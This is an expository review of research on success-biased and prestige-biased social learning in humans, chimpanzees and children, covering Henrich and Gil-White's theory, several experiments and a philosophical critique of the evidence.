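# Copying the successful and the prestigious in human cultural learning

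## What are success bias and prestige bias, and why would people have them?

Success bias and prestige bias are two tendencies in how people choose whom to learn from. People with a success bias copy those who visibly do well at a task or earn more than others. People with a prestige bias copy those whom others respect, watch or copy, treating that regard as an indirect sign of success. Anthropologists, psychologists and biologists use both terms in the study of cultural evolution, which examines how skills, beliefs, tastes and norms pass from person to person, and why some become common while others die out. Interest in prestige is older than the field. Offord, Brand and Kendal (2024), in *Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, trace it to worries about propaganda in the early twentieth century; sociologists later dropped the subject, and researchers on cultural evolution revived it.

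The learner is the person who copies, and the demonstrator is the person they copy (called a "model" in much of the literature). A trait is anything that can pass between them, from a knot to a moral conviction.

### Why copy anyone?

A young hunter has to decide how long to make his arrows. He could learn individually, by making arrows of many lengths, shooting each kind for a season and counting what he brings home, but this would take time and lose him meals. Or he could learn socially, from other people. In *Cultural Evolution*, Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015) describe a version in which he gives his arrows the average length of those used by the community's three most successful hunters. Neither he nor they need to understand aerodynamics. If everyone learns this way, some length is best, and imperfect copying keeps the lengths varied, the community's arrows will converge on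 the best length under many conditions.

Chudek and his co-authors argue that social learning is advantageous where finding things out alone is hard and the environment fluctuates a lot, but not too much. Where trial and error is easy, watching others is wasted effort. If the environment hardly changes, genes can encode the right behaviour more efficiently, and if it changes completely in each generation, the habits of the old are useless to the young.

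*Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) cites Alan Rogers's result that random copying does not necessarily leave learners fitter than individual learning does. Random copiers discover nothing new, so as they become more common, fewer people check the world for themselves and the information in circulation becomes outdated. Researchers therefore turned to selective copying.

With a content bias, the young hunter picks a trait for its own features, such as the longest arrow he sees, no matter who owns it. With a conformity bias, he is disproportionately likely to copy the most common trait. If 60 of 100 hunters use bone points, someone who copies a hunter at random has a 60% chance of ending up with bone, and a conformist has a higher chance. With a success bias or a prestige bias, he first chooses a person to learn from and then copies what that person does.

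### From indirect bias to prestige

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson began the formal study of this second kind of choice, which they called indirect bias in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Under direct bias (their name for content bias), a learner compares the arrows. Under indirect bias, he decides whose arrows to copy by looking at something else about the demonstrators, such as the size of their catch. *Model 4*, part of a modelling tutorial by the cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi, includes the key proviso that a demonstrator's success may or may not derive from the traits the learner copies.

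Boyd and Richerson had also suggested prestige as an indirect cue to success, but Nakata and his co-authors point out that the learners in Boyd and Richerson's mathematical model copy successful demonstrators. By present definitions, that is success bias. Sixteen years later, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White presented the full theory of prestige in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Their argument has four steps.

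1. People differ in skill, and a learner gains by copying the more skilful. Natural selection therefore favoured learners who could rank the available demonstrators and copy the best.
2. Excellent demonstrators are few, and a distant view of one is not worth much. Hunting well takes bow-making, aim, tracking and a quiet approach, and perhaps also sound sleep and a diet that keeps the eyes good. To pick all this up a learner has to stay close to the hunter for a long time.
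3. Learners pay for that access with deference. They praise the hunter, help him unasked and release him from some of his social obligations. Henrich and Gil-White think that people evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves in this way, and it need not be conscious.
4. Once many learners do this, anyone can see who receives the deference. A newcomer who has never watched a hunt can start with the man whom everybody else courts, and the result is a general preference for popular demonstrators.

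The last step matters because skill is hard to see. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the theory and its tests, gives the example of hunting large game scattered over a wide area, where a hunter's returns vary for many reasons besides his skill. A learner who watches three hunts may choose to copy the luckiest hunter. A hunter's prestige reflects what many people saw over many hunts, so some of the luck averages out.

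The two reviewers themselves raise a difficulty with the third step. If a crowd defers to the same hunter, each member has only a small chance of learning anything from him, so deferring may bring almost no benefit. The more people agree about whom to learn from, the less the next newcomer gains by deferring. Newcomers could still learn by watching from the edge of the crowd, but then the theory has to explain why they would defer to him.

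Deference alone does not show prestige, since people also defer to those they fear. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich) defines dominance as the side of social rank that arises from aggression, threats and intimidation. Dominant people coerce others into deferring to them, while prestigious people are deferred to freely because they have something to offer. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) cites research on university sports teams in which the prestige and dominance hierarchies were uncorrelated.

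Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, simulated 5,000 generations to test whether a preference for copying popular individuals could evolve in this way. Their population of 2,000 individuals split at random into groups of 20 and worked through 40 trials of a task. On each trial, every individual chose a group member to copy, based on how often the group had copied each member so far and how each member had scored on one, three, five or ten earlier trials. Individuals who copied abler members left more offspring, and the offspring inherited, with mutations, their parents' sensitivity to each kind of information.

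In Morgan and colleagues' simulation, sensitivity to prestige evolved to an exponent of about 3, which means that a member whom others have copied twice as often as a rival carries eight times the weight. The same team estimated the exponent at 2.76 in an online experiment with human participants. But the simulated individuals always came to put more weight on prestige than on past scores, whereas the human participants put more on scores once they could see at least three of them. Morgan and colleagues suspect that prestige in real life picks up irrelevant influences, which their simulation left out. The simulation also left out the trade of deference for access, since deferring to someone in it means only copying them. The result therefore supports the fourth step of Henrich and Gil-White's argument but has little bearing on the third.

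### What a learner looks at

Jiménez and Mesoudi sort the cues people use to judge skill into two groups. First-order cues are characteristics of the demonstrator, such as age, wealth, a job title, an expensive suit or a confident manner. They are easy to observe, but their usefulness depends on the setting. A suit doesn't raise a man's standing among punks, though a multicoloured Mohawk might, and age stops indicating useful knowledge when the knowledge people need changes. Some cues are also easy to fake. An overconfident hunter can seem skilled until he has to hunt. Generosity is harder to fake, because a man with little meat can't give much away, but a man who inherited his wealth can be generous without being competent at anything.

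A second-order cue is how other people behave towards the demonstrator, such as whether they watch him, seek his company, defer to him or copy him. A would-be demonstrator cannot easily fake this cue, and it changes as opinions change. Nakata and his co-authors compare it to conformity applied to people instead of traits, because those whom many copy attract still more copiers. Its weakness is that a small early lead can grow whether or not the demonstrator is skilled.

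### Why learners would copy so much

A learner who has found the best hunter still has to decide what to copy. Chudek and colleagues invent a prehistoric hunter called Big Bruce, who is rich, has many wives and holds everyone's attention. An onlooker cannot tell whether his success comes from his spears, his hunting grounds, the hour he sets out, the way he shaves his head or the gods he worships. Selection can therefore favour copying everything about Bruce, which is the theory's most important consequence for the spread of values.

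Copying all of a successful person's visible habits can make sense even if only one of them causes the success. Suppose Bruce has ten such habits. Adopting each one leaves a learner worse off by *c*, but the one that causes his success also brings a benefit of *B*. Copying all ten yields *B* − 10*c*, copying one at random yields *B*/10 − *c* on average, and copying none yields nothing. Copying all ten is therefore the best of these options when *B* is larger than 10*c*, even though the learner adopts nine useless habits along with the useful one. Jiménez and Mesoudi's examples of such useless habits are a magic charm and a tattoo. These are accompanying traits, which are common among successful people but don't cause their success.

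The same reviewers suggest another possible reason for copying a good hunter in areas other than hunting, which Henrich and Gil-White did not consider. Some traits, such as perseverance or general intelligence, help in many areas. If these traits explain the hunter's success, his views on farming may also be better than average, and a learner who copies them is making a reasonable guess.

Learners who copy successful people wholesale can be exploited. Bruce could announce that the secret of his success is for everyone to give him half their meat. Henrich has proposed that people evolved to guard against this by doubting claims that the speaker's own actions do not support. This would protect them if Bruce did not practise what he preached, but not if he sincerely followed a harmful habit himself.

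A trait can benefit its owner without being good. Evolutionary researchers call a trait adaptive if it helps its bearer survive and reproduce, which it can do at other people's expense. From here on, "good values" means conduct, such as cooperation, honesty and helping, that benefits others and that learners would endorse on reflection. Suppose Bruce shares his meat but also lies to rivals about where the game is. His sharing fits this definition, but his lying doesn't, even if it keeps him fed. The length of his arrows is morally neutral. Requiring endorsement on reflection excludes cases like the tribute of meat, which benefits someone else but which a learner would be unlikely to endorse once he saw why he was giving it. People who reflect will still disagree about hard cases, so the definition works best for clear ones.

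### What the theory predicts

Jiménez and Mesoudi collect the claims that an observer could check. Most come from Henrich and Gil-White, and later researchers added the ones about missing information and inexperience.

- Skilled and knowledgeable people have more prestige than others, and older people tend to have more than younger ones.
- Others freely defer to skilled people, pay more attention to them and seek to be near them.
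- People copy the prestigious in preference to the rest, above all when they cannot observe success or can judge it only with difficulty.
- Young or inexperienced people rely on prestige more than experienced people do.
- Prestigious people have influence outside the field in which they earned their prestige.

Some of these predictions are less secure as deductions than others. A rival account by Henrich and others implies the opposite of the prediction about experience. In that account, children learn first from parents and neighbours, who are easy to reach, and later turn to prestigious demonstrators to improve on what they have learned, so reliance on prestige should grow with age. Jiménez and Mesoudi find Henrich and Gil-White inconsistent about influence outside one's field, treating prestige as specific to a field in one passage and as reaching beyond it in another. The third prediction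 is the central one, and experimenters have tested it on adults and children.

### Do only humans do it?

Henrich and Gil-White also held that prestige is probably unique to humans, whereas dominance is common among social animals. They reasoned that prestige requires learners who can copy accurately enough to benefit from an expert, and other species mostly cannot. Boyd and Richerson (1996) had already observed that social learning in animals mostly spreads behaviour that each individual could have worked out alone, as when young rats come to like a food that they smell on another rat's fur.

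In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010) tested the claim with two captive groups near Atlanta. In each group they trained two females to collect plastic tokens and drop them into a container in exchange for food. One female was older, ranked near the top of her group and had introduced new behaviour to it before, while the other was younger, ranked near the bottom and had no such record. The two used different containers, one spotted and one striped, placed ten metres apart. The older female used the spotted container in one group and the striped one in the other, so that a preference for spots or stripes could not explain the result. For ten days the other chimpanzees could watch both females. Within each group, the two gave the same number of demonstrations (33 each in one group, 46 each in the other) for equal rewards.

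In both groups, when the other chimpanzees got their own tokens, they put significantly more of them into the senior female's container. The result is very strong when all the tokens are pooled (*P* < 0.0001), but pooling treats each token as a separate observation even though the same animals dropped many. It is safer to compare individual animals. That comparison uses the eight chimpanzees who preferred one container or the other, and it is significant on a one-tailed test (*P* < 0.05).

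So chimpanzees do care who the demonstrator is, which counts against a sharp line between humans and other apes. It is much less clear whether they care about prestige. The senior females differed from the junior ones in rank, age and past success, and the experiment had only four demonstrators, so no analysis of the data can separate the three. If the chimpanzees were responding to past success, they showed a success bias. If they were responding to age, they followed a first-order cue, and if they were responding to rank, they may have been following dominance. Horner and colleagues acknowledge that further experiments would be needed to separate these influences. They doubt that fear played a part, because they saw no aggression connected with the task and the observers sat equally far from both females.

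That equal distance also fits poorly with the researchers' own interpretation, because Henrich and Gil-White expect learners to seek out the company of a prestigious demonstrator, and these chimpanzees did not. The experiment also had no second-order cue that the researchers could vary. To show prestige bias in the full sense, an experimenter would have to choose two demonstrators with the same age, rank and track record, let the observers see other chimpanzees attend to only one of them, and find that the observers copied that one.

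## Do adults copy the successful and the prestigious?

Experiments on adults can separate influences that the chimpanzee experiment did not. A researcher can show participants other people's scores, show only how much attention each person has attracted, or show both and record which one participants use.

### Copying high scorers

Much of this work uses a computer game called the virtual arrowhead task. In *The Cultural Transmission of Great Basin Projectile-Point Technology I*, Mesoudi and O'Brien (2008) used it to investigate a difference between prehistoric stone points from two parts of the western United States. Points made in central Nevada around AD 300–600 have uniform designs, and longer points tend to be wider (the correlation between maximum length and maximum width is 0.58). In points of about the same age from eastern California, the correlation is only 0.24. Bettinger and Eerkens,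 who had compared the two regions, proposed that the Nevadans copied the whole design of a single successful hunter, while the Californians adjusted each dimension separately by trial and error.

Mesoudi and O'Brien recreated both ways of learning. Each participant first saw a list of earlier players with their success rates and copied the design of one of them. Later, participants changed their designs without seeing anyone else's. The features of the points correlated with one another significantly more strongly when participants copied than when they experimented alone, as the explanation requires. Participants who could copy each other during play outscored those who could only experiment, especially when experimenting was costly and the game had several good designs of unequal quality.

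The reason is how the game awards points. Length, width and thickness each have two good values, the lesser worth two-thirds as much as the better, and a small departure from either lowers the score. That makes eight combinations of good values, only one of which is the best. Any small change lowers the score of a player who has settled on one of the other seven, so he is likely to stop there. He can jump to a better design by copying a higher scorer, without trying the poor ones in between. Mesoudi has criticised many models and some experiments for using unrealistically simple problems, and having several good designs makes the arrowhead task harder and more like real technology.

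In the first phase of that experiment, the researchers asked everyone to copy somebody, so that phase cannot show how often people would choose to copy. Mesoudi's next study, *An experimental simulation of the “copy-successful-individuals” cultural learning strategy* (2008), let participants improve their arrowheads either by trial and error or by copying another participant. Jiménez and Mesoudi list it among the experiments in which people tended to copy successful individuals. But Western participants in the arrowhead task have copied less than would have been best for them. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* compares British students with Chinese students in Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China. On each of 90 hunts, the students could copy one of five demonstrators after seeing how well each had done. Copying was more common in China, so the reluctance to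 copy is at least partly cultural.

People can also consider how well a practice has worked, regardless of who follows it. In *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) studied how learners combine what they see of other people's earnings and of the majority's behaviour. They began with an evolutionary model in which everyone chooses between two behaviours, such as planting one of two crops. Suppose the better crop gives a big harvest in three years out of four and the worse one in one year out of four. A learner looks at three adults picked at random. A conformist plants what most of them planted, while a learner with a success bias plants whichever crop gave the higher average harvest among the three. McElreath and colleagues added a combined strategy, "pay-off conformity", in which the learner compares harvests first and follows the majority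 only if the harvests tie.

When half of all adults plant the better crop, a conformist has a 50% chance of planting it too, no better than someone who copies at random, while a learner with a success bias has a 72% chance. He makes mistakes when luck misleads him. For example, if two of his three neighbours plant the better crop but one of them has a bad year, and the third has a good year with the worse crop, he picks the worse crop. When 80% of adults already plant the better crop, success bias gives him a 90% chance of getting it. Pay-off conformity gives him 92%, because the majority is then a good guide when harvests tie. In simulations of 5,000 generations, either success bias or pay-off conformity took over the population unless the environment was very unstable and the burden of individual learning was too great for its benefit.

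McElreath and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants had wide freedom over whom to learn from and how. They used each strategy to predict every choice and compared how well the predictions matched what participants did. The data strongly suggested that most participants used both the average earnings from each option and the number of people choosing it, in the order that pay-off conformity describes.

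These participants were attending to successful options more than to successful people. Someone who works out the average harvest for each crop has no reason to copy anything else from the farmer with the biggest harvest. The arrowhead task is closer to what Henrich and Gil-White had in mind, because participants pick one person and can copy that person's whole design.

In some experiments most people do not copy at all. Mesoudi and O'Brien describe a study by McElreath and others (2005), in which groups of six to ten people repeatedly chose between two crops and could see what one or all of the others had planted. Most participants ignored this information, even when copying was the better strategy according to mathematical models. Some reluctance is sensible, since copiers depend on other people to find things out. In a game by Kameda and Nakanishi (2002), groups of six had to work out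 which of two places hid a rabbit, and they settled into a stable mix of people who paid to search and people who copied for free. Raising the price of searching increased the share of copiers. But a sensible division of labour cannot explain why people copy less than would be best according to the models.

### Copying those whom others watch

To test for prestige bias, an experimenter has to replace scores with a sign of other people's regard. Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012), in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, did this by adding viewing times to the arrowhead task. In their experiment, 113 University of Missouri students played three seasons of 30 hunts and could earn up to 1,000 calories per hunt. Changing an arrowhead by trial and error used up 167 calories, while copying used none.

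A student who chose to copy saw five arrowheads. Clicking on one showed how many seconds each of four other people had spent looking at it. The researchers told the students that these were real people in other groups, but a computer generated the times at random, between zero and 20 seconds, regardless of the arrowhead's quality. The researchers excluded the 27% of students who said afterwards that they had not believed the story. The main analysis covers 80 people.

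In the first two seasons, the students had only viewing times to guide them, and they tended to choose arrowheads that others had looked at for longer. For each of four arrowheads, an extra second of viewing raised the odds of choosing it over a fifth, the baseline, by only 2.2% to 4.8%. The effect was statistically significant for two of the four and only a trend for the other two. It compounds with each second, so thirteen extra seconds would multiply the odds by about 1.8 for the arrowhead with the strongest effect and by about 1.3 for the one with the weakest.

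In the third season the students also saw hunting scores. If prestige is only a stand-in for success, they should now have relied on the scores. Atkisson and colleagues fitted three statistical models to the choices, one using viewing times, one using scores and one using both. The first two fitted almost equally well, and the team concluded that the students used viewing times and scores equally, although one of them was random. They suggested that people rely on prestige in everyday life and carry the habit into the laboratory. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest other explanations: two seasons with only viewing times may have trained the students to use them, or people may need to watch success for longer before they trust it.

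But the students may have made little use of either cue. Two models can fit equally well because both cues guided the students' choices or because neither did much, and Atkisson and colleagues report no comparison with a model that leaves out both. If each cue had contributed separately, the model with both should have fitted clearly better than the others. Adding scores to the model with viewing times added 20 parameters but raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by only 3.2. Twenty useless parameters would be expected to raise it by about 10. So unless the two cues largely overlapped, the third season gives little evidence that the students used either.

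Another problem is that, according to the team's description of the procedure, the students saw the recent scores of the people who had looked at an arrowhead, not the score of the person who had made it. If that description is right, the students could not have applied a success bias to the demonstrators.

The students' own results influenced them more clearly, and they copied when they were doing badly. Relative to their season averages, students who copied had scored 37 calories lower over the previous three hunts than those who looked at an arrowhead but didn't copy it. Students did not generally rely more on viewing times after the game changed which design was best, although the researchers had expected them to.

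### Letting prestige arise by itself

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let participants create prestige themselves instead of using invented viewing times. They recruited 269 people online in 30 groups of up to ten, and 225 finished. Everyone in a group took the same quiz at the same time, with 100 two-choice questions on geography, art history, recognising languages and judging which of two things weighs more. Participants had 15 seconds per question. They could answer it themselves or press "Ask Someone Else" and copy the answer of a group member who had already answered. Participants received $10, plus another $20 if they scored above 85%.

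A person's prestige was the number of times others had copied them during the first 40 questions. The three conditions differed in what copiers could see, and therefore in whether prestige was useful to them.

| Condition | What copiers saw in questions 1–40 | What they could choose to see in questions 41–100 | What they preferred | How often they copied in questions 41–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
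| Control | Random ID numbers | ID numbers or prestige | No clear preference | 9% |
| Prestige | Scores so far | ID numbers or prestige | Prestige | 13.5% |
| Success | Scores so far | Scores from questions 1–40 or prestige | Scores | 15% |

In the control condition, early copiers chose whom to copy by meaningless numbers, so how often someone had been copied was no help to later copiers. In the other two conditions, early copiers could see scores and took the answer of the highest scorer available 94.3% of the time, which made their choices a useful guide. When participants in those conditions later looked at prestige, they took the answer of the most-copied person available 97.6% of the time.

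The choices in the second part of the quiz largely support the theory. Participants who had to choose between prestige and ID numbers clearly preferred prestige when it was based on scores. Participants who could see scores directly clearly preferred them to prestige, contrary to what Atkisson and colleagues concluded from their third season.

The control condition is less decisive than the researchers suggest. They had predicted that participants would show no preference there, and the range of plausible values includes that result. But the range is wide, and the central estimate is that participants would choose prestige about 83% of the time. So the experiment shows that people use prestige when it is informative, but not that they ignore it when it is worthless.

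The researchers also recorded how prestige formed. In 16 of the 20 groups that could see scores, the most popular member was copied more than ten times, compared with two of the ten control groups, which could not see scores. The three best players overall, who each got more than 90% of the answers right, were all in control groups and were copied only two, three and five times. Their knowledge brought them little prestige because nobody could see it. Some people must be able to recognise skill before prestige can guide others to it.

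Even in this experiment, people mostly answered for themselves. Of the 225 who finished, 155 copied on fewer than ten questions, and 68 of those never copied. Another 19 copied on more than half the questions, one of them on 96. Where scores or score-based prestige were available, those who copied more tended to score higher. But people copied too little to make a reliable difference to average scores, which were 69.7% in the prestige condition, 69.5% in the success condition and 66.9% in the control.

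Two pilot studies help explain these results. In the first, participants copied so little that Brand and colleagues asked why. Comments suggested that the word "copy" reminded people of cheating in tests, so the researchers changed the button to "Ask Someone Else". The same pilot used people's favourite hobbies in place of ID numbers, and participants chose to see hobbies as often as prestige. People with certain hobbies, such as gardening, did score better on the quiz, but participants had no way of knowing this. They may have guessed that hobbies were a clue to knowledge, or simply found them more interesting.

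The second pilot, in Finland, used a visual puzzle. Participants uncovered squares in a grid to guess a hidden pattern, and they could copy each other's guesses. They used prestige least when they could see other people's success for free. When they had to pay to see it, they used prestige as much as when prestige was the only cue available. This closely matches Henrich and Gil-White's reasoning.

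### When does prestige make no difference?

Prestige has had no detectable effect in some other settings. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe an experiment by Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) on quotations, which people often misattribute to the famous. Participants first rated quotations without names. The researchers then presented the same quotations with either a famous name, such as Vincent van Gogh, or an invented one, such as Winston Perkins. The famous names made no statistically detectable difference to the ratings. A quotation's rating without a name predicted its rating with one.

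Acerbi and Tehrani point out that judging whether you like a quotation takes no expertise and that nobody gained or lost anything by their choice. Participants therefore had no need to rely on van Gogh's reputation. Some may also have taken Winston Perkins for a distinguished person they had not heard of, in which case the experiment compared two kinds of prestigious author.

The philosopher of science Chellappoo (2020) mentions another null result in *Rethinking prestige bias*. If people evolved to learn from the prestigious, they should remember and pass on what prestigious people tell them more accurately than what others tell them. Jiménez and Mesoudi tested this and found no evidence of it. Their study challenges the theory more directly than the quotations experiment does, because it measured transmission itself.

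Other results depend on who the participants are. Verpooten and Dewitte (2017) showed portraits to art experts and laypeople, and told some of them that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The museum's name had little influence on laypeople, who preferred the more attractive faces. Experts liked the pictures more when they thought the museum owned them, and this seemed to work through their admiration for the artists. This seems to contradict the prediction that inexperienced people rely more on prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that experts use prestige more when the judgement is both more important and more difficult for them than for laypeople. An expert has to decide whether the picture is good art, while a layperson can simply enjoy an attractive face.

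Little and others (2015) found, as predicted, that younger women rated men's faces as more attractive when the photograph paired the man with a woman who had a high popularity score. Older women did not show this effect, but they were often rating men much younger than themselves, so Jiménez and Mesoudi think the difference may reflect the age gap between rater and man rather than the rater's experience.

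They also object that liking something is different from copying it or passing it on. People dislike disgusting stories, for example, but readily pass them on. Even within one study, results can depend on what is measured. In an experiment by Jiménez and others (2018), anti-vaccination messages did not spread better than other messages. In an exploratory analysis, though, anti-vaccination messages influenced people's vaccination decisions especially strongly when they came from doctors.

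Together, the experiments suggest that people use prestige when a task is hard, when they have something to gain from getting it right, and when they cannot easily see who is succeeding. Only the last condition has good experimental support. Brand and colleagues varied whether scores were visible, and their Finnish pilot varied the cost of seeing them. The evidence for the other two conditions comes mainly from comparing studies that also differ in their participants, measures and definitions of prestige. A researcher could test both conditions properly by running Brand and colleagues' quiz with easy and hard questions, and with and without the bonus.

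Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. Garfield and others searched more than a thousand ethnographic texts on leadership from 60 cultures and found little sign that people preferentially copy the prestigious. Jiménez and Mesoudi caution that earlier anthropologists were not very interested in how people learn, so they may have seen such copying without writing it down.

Evidence from Fiji is more positive. Some fish and other sea animals there carry toxins that are dangerous to unborn and nursing infants, and local taboos forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat them. When Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich (2010) asked women how they had learned the taboos, most named older female relatives. But almost a quarter said they had also learned from *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" whom the community respects for their knowledge of medicine and birth. Henrich and Henrich interpret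 this as prestige bias, which they think improves on what women learn from their families.

### Would a learner without a prestige bias do the same?

Chellappoo offers a simpler reading of the Fijian case. She imagines a woman in Cambridge who is pregnant for the first time. The woman asks her mother and her doctor what to avoid, looks at the health service's website and gives up brie, which can carry dangerous bacteria. She can say why she trusted each source. Explaining her behaviour doesn't require an evolved bias, yet she has learned much as the women in Fiji did, from an older relative and then from respected experts.

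Chellappoo argues that we already have a good everyday account of people as agents who pursue goals with limited information. A prestige bias is worth adding only if it predicts something different. She thinks it would if it worked automatically, outside conscious control. People would then copy the prestigious even where prestige had nothing to do with skill, have difficulty adjusting to circumstances, and often be unable to say why they had copied. The bias should also reach beyond the field in which a person earned prestige, an issue that Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) address directly in *Trusting the experts*. Each time researchers add a condition, such as limiting the bias to hard tasks or to cases where prestige tracks success, the hypothesis fits the evidence better, but the biased learner looks more like someone choosing sensibly whom to copy.

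Brand and colleagues' results fit her alternative well. Their participants used prestige when it carried information and dropped it when they could see scores. The researchers see this flexibility as support for prestige bias theory. It does match what Henrich and Gil-White predicted, but a person who simply wanted to win the bonus would behave the same way.

The two accounts predict different choices in the control condition, where prestige was uninformative. A learner with an automatic bias should still have preferred it, whereas one who reasoned about it should have been indifferent. The estimate favoured prestige but was too uncertain to rule out indifference. A larger version of this condition would be a good test of Chellappoo's objection, especially if the experimenters charged a small fee for seeing prestige, because a learner who understood that it was useless would refuse to pay.

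The arrowhead experiment looks like better evidence for the bias, because the students followed viewing times that had no connection to quality. But they did not know this, and a student who believed the cover story could reasonably guess that people look longer at better arrowheads. Chellappoo adds that the students had to read a list of seconds and work out what it meant, which sounds like deliberate thought. They also never saw anyone defer to another person.

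She also objects that researchers in such experiments build the theory into the measurement by defining prestige as being watched. This is like testing whether depressed people have low serotonin by defining depression as low serotonin. Stephen Hawking had great prestige, but very few people were trying to copy him. Her objection is fair if we want to know whether admiration leads to copying, since neither Atkisson and colleagues nor Brand and colleagues measured admiration. It is weaker against the narrower claim that newcomers use other people's attention or copying as a clue to whom they should learn from, because attention and copying are the right things to vary when testing that claim.

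Chellappoo also suggests that the students may have been conformists, who took a long viewing time to mean that other people were choosing that arrowhead. This is plausible for the arrowheads but would not explain the quiz results. In the quiz, participants used how often each player had been copied on the first 40 questions to choose whom to copy on the next 60. They could not infer from those earlier copying decisions how the majority would answer a later question.

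The best evidence Chellappoo finds for an automatic bias comes from Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. Users in one study ranked social influence low among their reasons for voting, but an earlier study had found that adding an artificial upvote to a piece of content made further upvotes more likely. Together, these results could mean that people follow others without noticing, though the two studies measured different things in different people. The votes also indicate the popularity of a post, not of its author, so they are a better example of conformity than of copying prestigious people.

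Chellappoo's alternative, that learners are goal-directed, risks being very hard to refute. In the quiz, people who copied more did better and a $20 bonus was at stake, but most people hardly copied. A defender of her account can say that they also wanted to avoid cheating or enjoyed answering for themselves, and comments from the first pilot lend this some support. But if we can add a goal whenever people don't do what would earn them the most, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the account. Chellappoo claims only that defenders of prestige bias have yet to show that their explanation is better than hers, and on the evidence from adults she is right.

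For some purposes it does not matter which side is right. Chellappoo accepts that if everyone trusts their doctor for good reasons, and doctors agree, the whole community will end up avoiding the same foods, just as it would if everyone had an automatic bias. The difference would show in habits unrelated to the doctor's expertise. A learner with a broad, automatic bias might take up the doctor's taste in music, which the woman in Cambridge has no reason to do.

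### Does the "mixed" verdict still hold?

Jiménez and Mesoudi concluded in 2019 that there was "mixed support" for prestige bias in both adults and children, and stressed how few studies there were. Only one experiment, the arrowhead study with viewing times, had compared prestige with success. Its results appeared to contradict the prediction that people stop using prestige to choose whom to copy once they can see scores.

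The evidence for that prediction has since improved. Brand and colleagues' quiz and their Finnish pilot support it, as does the online experiment by Morgan and colleagues (2026), in which enough past scores outweighed prestige. For adults, then, "mixed" now seems too cautious a verdict on the claim that people who want to copy someone, and cannot see who is successful, will follow those whom others copy. It is still a fair verdict on prestige bias as a general tendency to prefer whatever prestigious people say or do. The newer experiments do not bear on the null results on quotations and on the transmission of information, and they do not show that the tendency is automatic.

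Brand and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their result. Their quiz tested factual knowledge, not a physical skill such as woodworking, which takes long observation to learn. In two of the three conditions, the early copiers had accurate scores that were clearly labelled and freely available. Hunters of scattered large game have no such scores. The quiz doesn't show whether prestige still leads learners to the right person when even the first copiers can barely tell who is skilled.

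## Whom do children copy?

Chellappoo's challenge was to show that a prestige bias works automatically. Young children are good subjects for testing this because a three-year-old is less likely than an adult in a quiz to reason that other people's attention is informative and act on it. Children also pick up many of their habits and ideas of right and wrong from adults, so a bias that works early in life could affect the values of a whole population.

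### Following the adult whom others watch

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, describe their two studies as the first direct tests of prestige bias in children. In the first, 23 three- and four-year-olds watched videos of two adults on opposite sides of a room playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders came in, stood between the adults and looked at just one of them for ten seconds, without showing any approval. This avoids an ambiguity in an earlier experiment by Fusaro and Harris (2008), in which four-year-olds learned words from a speaker at whom bystanders nodded and smiled. A nod might mean that the word is right, not that the speaker is generally worth learning from.

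Each adult then appeared alone in further videos. One put balls into an unfamiliar toy and the other put in blocks. One drank blue water and grimaced at the yellow, while the other did the reverse. Each used the made-up word "stroop" for a different object. Before the bystanders arrived, the adults had disagreed about two kinds of cracker. The children then played with the toy themselves, chose a drink and a cracker, and handed over the object they thought was the stroop.

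| Choice | Odds ratio for the watched adult | 95% confidence interval | Approximate share of choices that followed her |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choices together | 2.37 | 1.22–4.58 | 61% |
| Objects | 8.25 | 1.15–59.00 | 74% |
| Food and drink | 4.09 | 1.02–16.38 | 67% |
| Words | 0.57 | Not significant | 43% |

The odds ratios make the children's preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that children copied an adult when the bystanders had watched her by the odds that they copied the same adult when the bystanders had ignored her. If the two adults were otherwise equally appealing, this ratio is the square of the odds of copying the watched adult. A ratio of 2.37 therefore means odds of about 1.54 to 1, or 61% of choices, and the last column applies the same conversion to the other rows. The confidence intervals are very wide, and the results for food and drink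 were significant only when the researchers pooled them.

Chudek and colleagues suggested two reasons why they found no effect on words. The word test always came last, so the children may have been tired. The children had also seen the bystanders watch someone play with a toy, and may have taken this as information about toys rather than words.

The second study tested the latter idea on 48 children. They saw videos of two women, one of whom was being watched by three bystanders. Some children saw the women drawing and building things, and others saw them eating and drinking. Every child then made two choices about objects and two about food or drink, in varying order. In one of these choices, each woman reached for a different handle on a sticker machine, and the video stopped before she used it, so the children could not see whose method worked. The children followed the watched woman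 69% of the time in the domain where the bystanders had watched her (an odds ratio of 4.75), and 52% of the time in the other domain, which was no different from chance.

This fits poorly with the idea that learners copy everything about Big Bruce. Seeing people watch a woman draw did not lead these children to copy her taste in drinks. Chudek and colleagues cite a similar result by Fawcett and Markson (2010), in which two-year-olds who shared someone's taste in food or television programmes copied that person's preferences only in the domain where their tastes matched. But the children in Chudek's second study could see exactly what the bystanders were watching. If Bruce's admirers follow him around all day, an onlooker has no such clue. Jiménez and Mesoudi predict more copying across domains when the available cues are noisy, but Chudek's study did not vary how noisy the cues were.

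The study also bears on Chellappoo's objection in what it found about awareness. After the four tests, the researchers asked the children whom the bystanders had been looking at. Only 22 of the 48 picked one of the women, and only 12 of those picked the right one. The children also didn't prefer the watched woman as a playmate. Chudek and colleagues conclude that the bias works outside conscious awareness, which is one of the signs of an automatic bias that Chellappoo asked for. The other sign, influence beyond the person's own field, was absent. The evidence on awareness is also inconclusive, because a child might have noticed the bystanders, used what she saw and forgotten it before she was asked.

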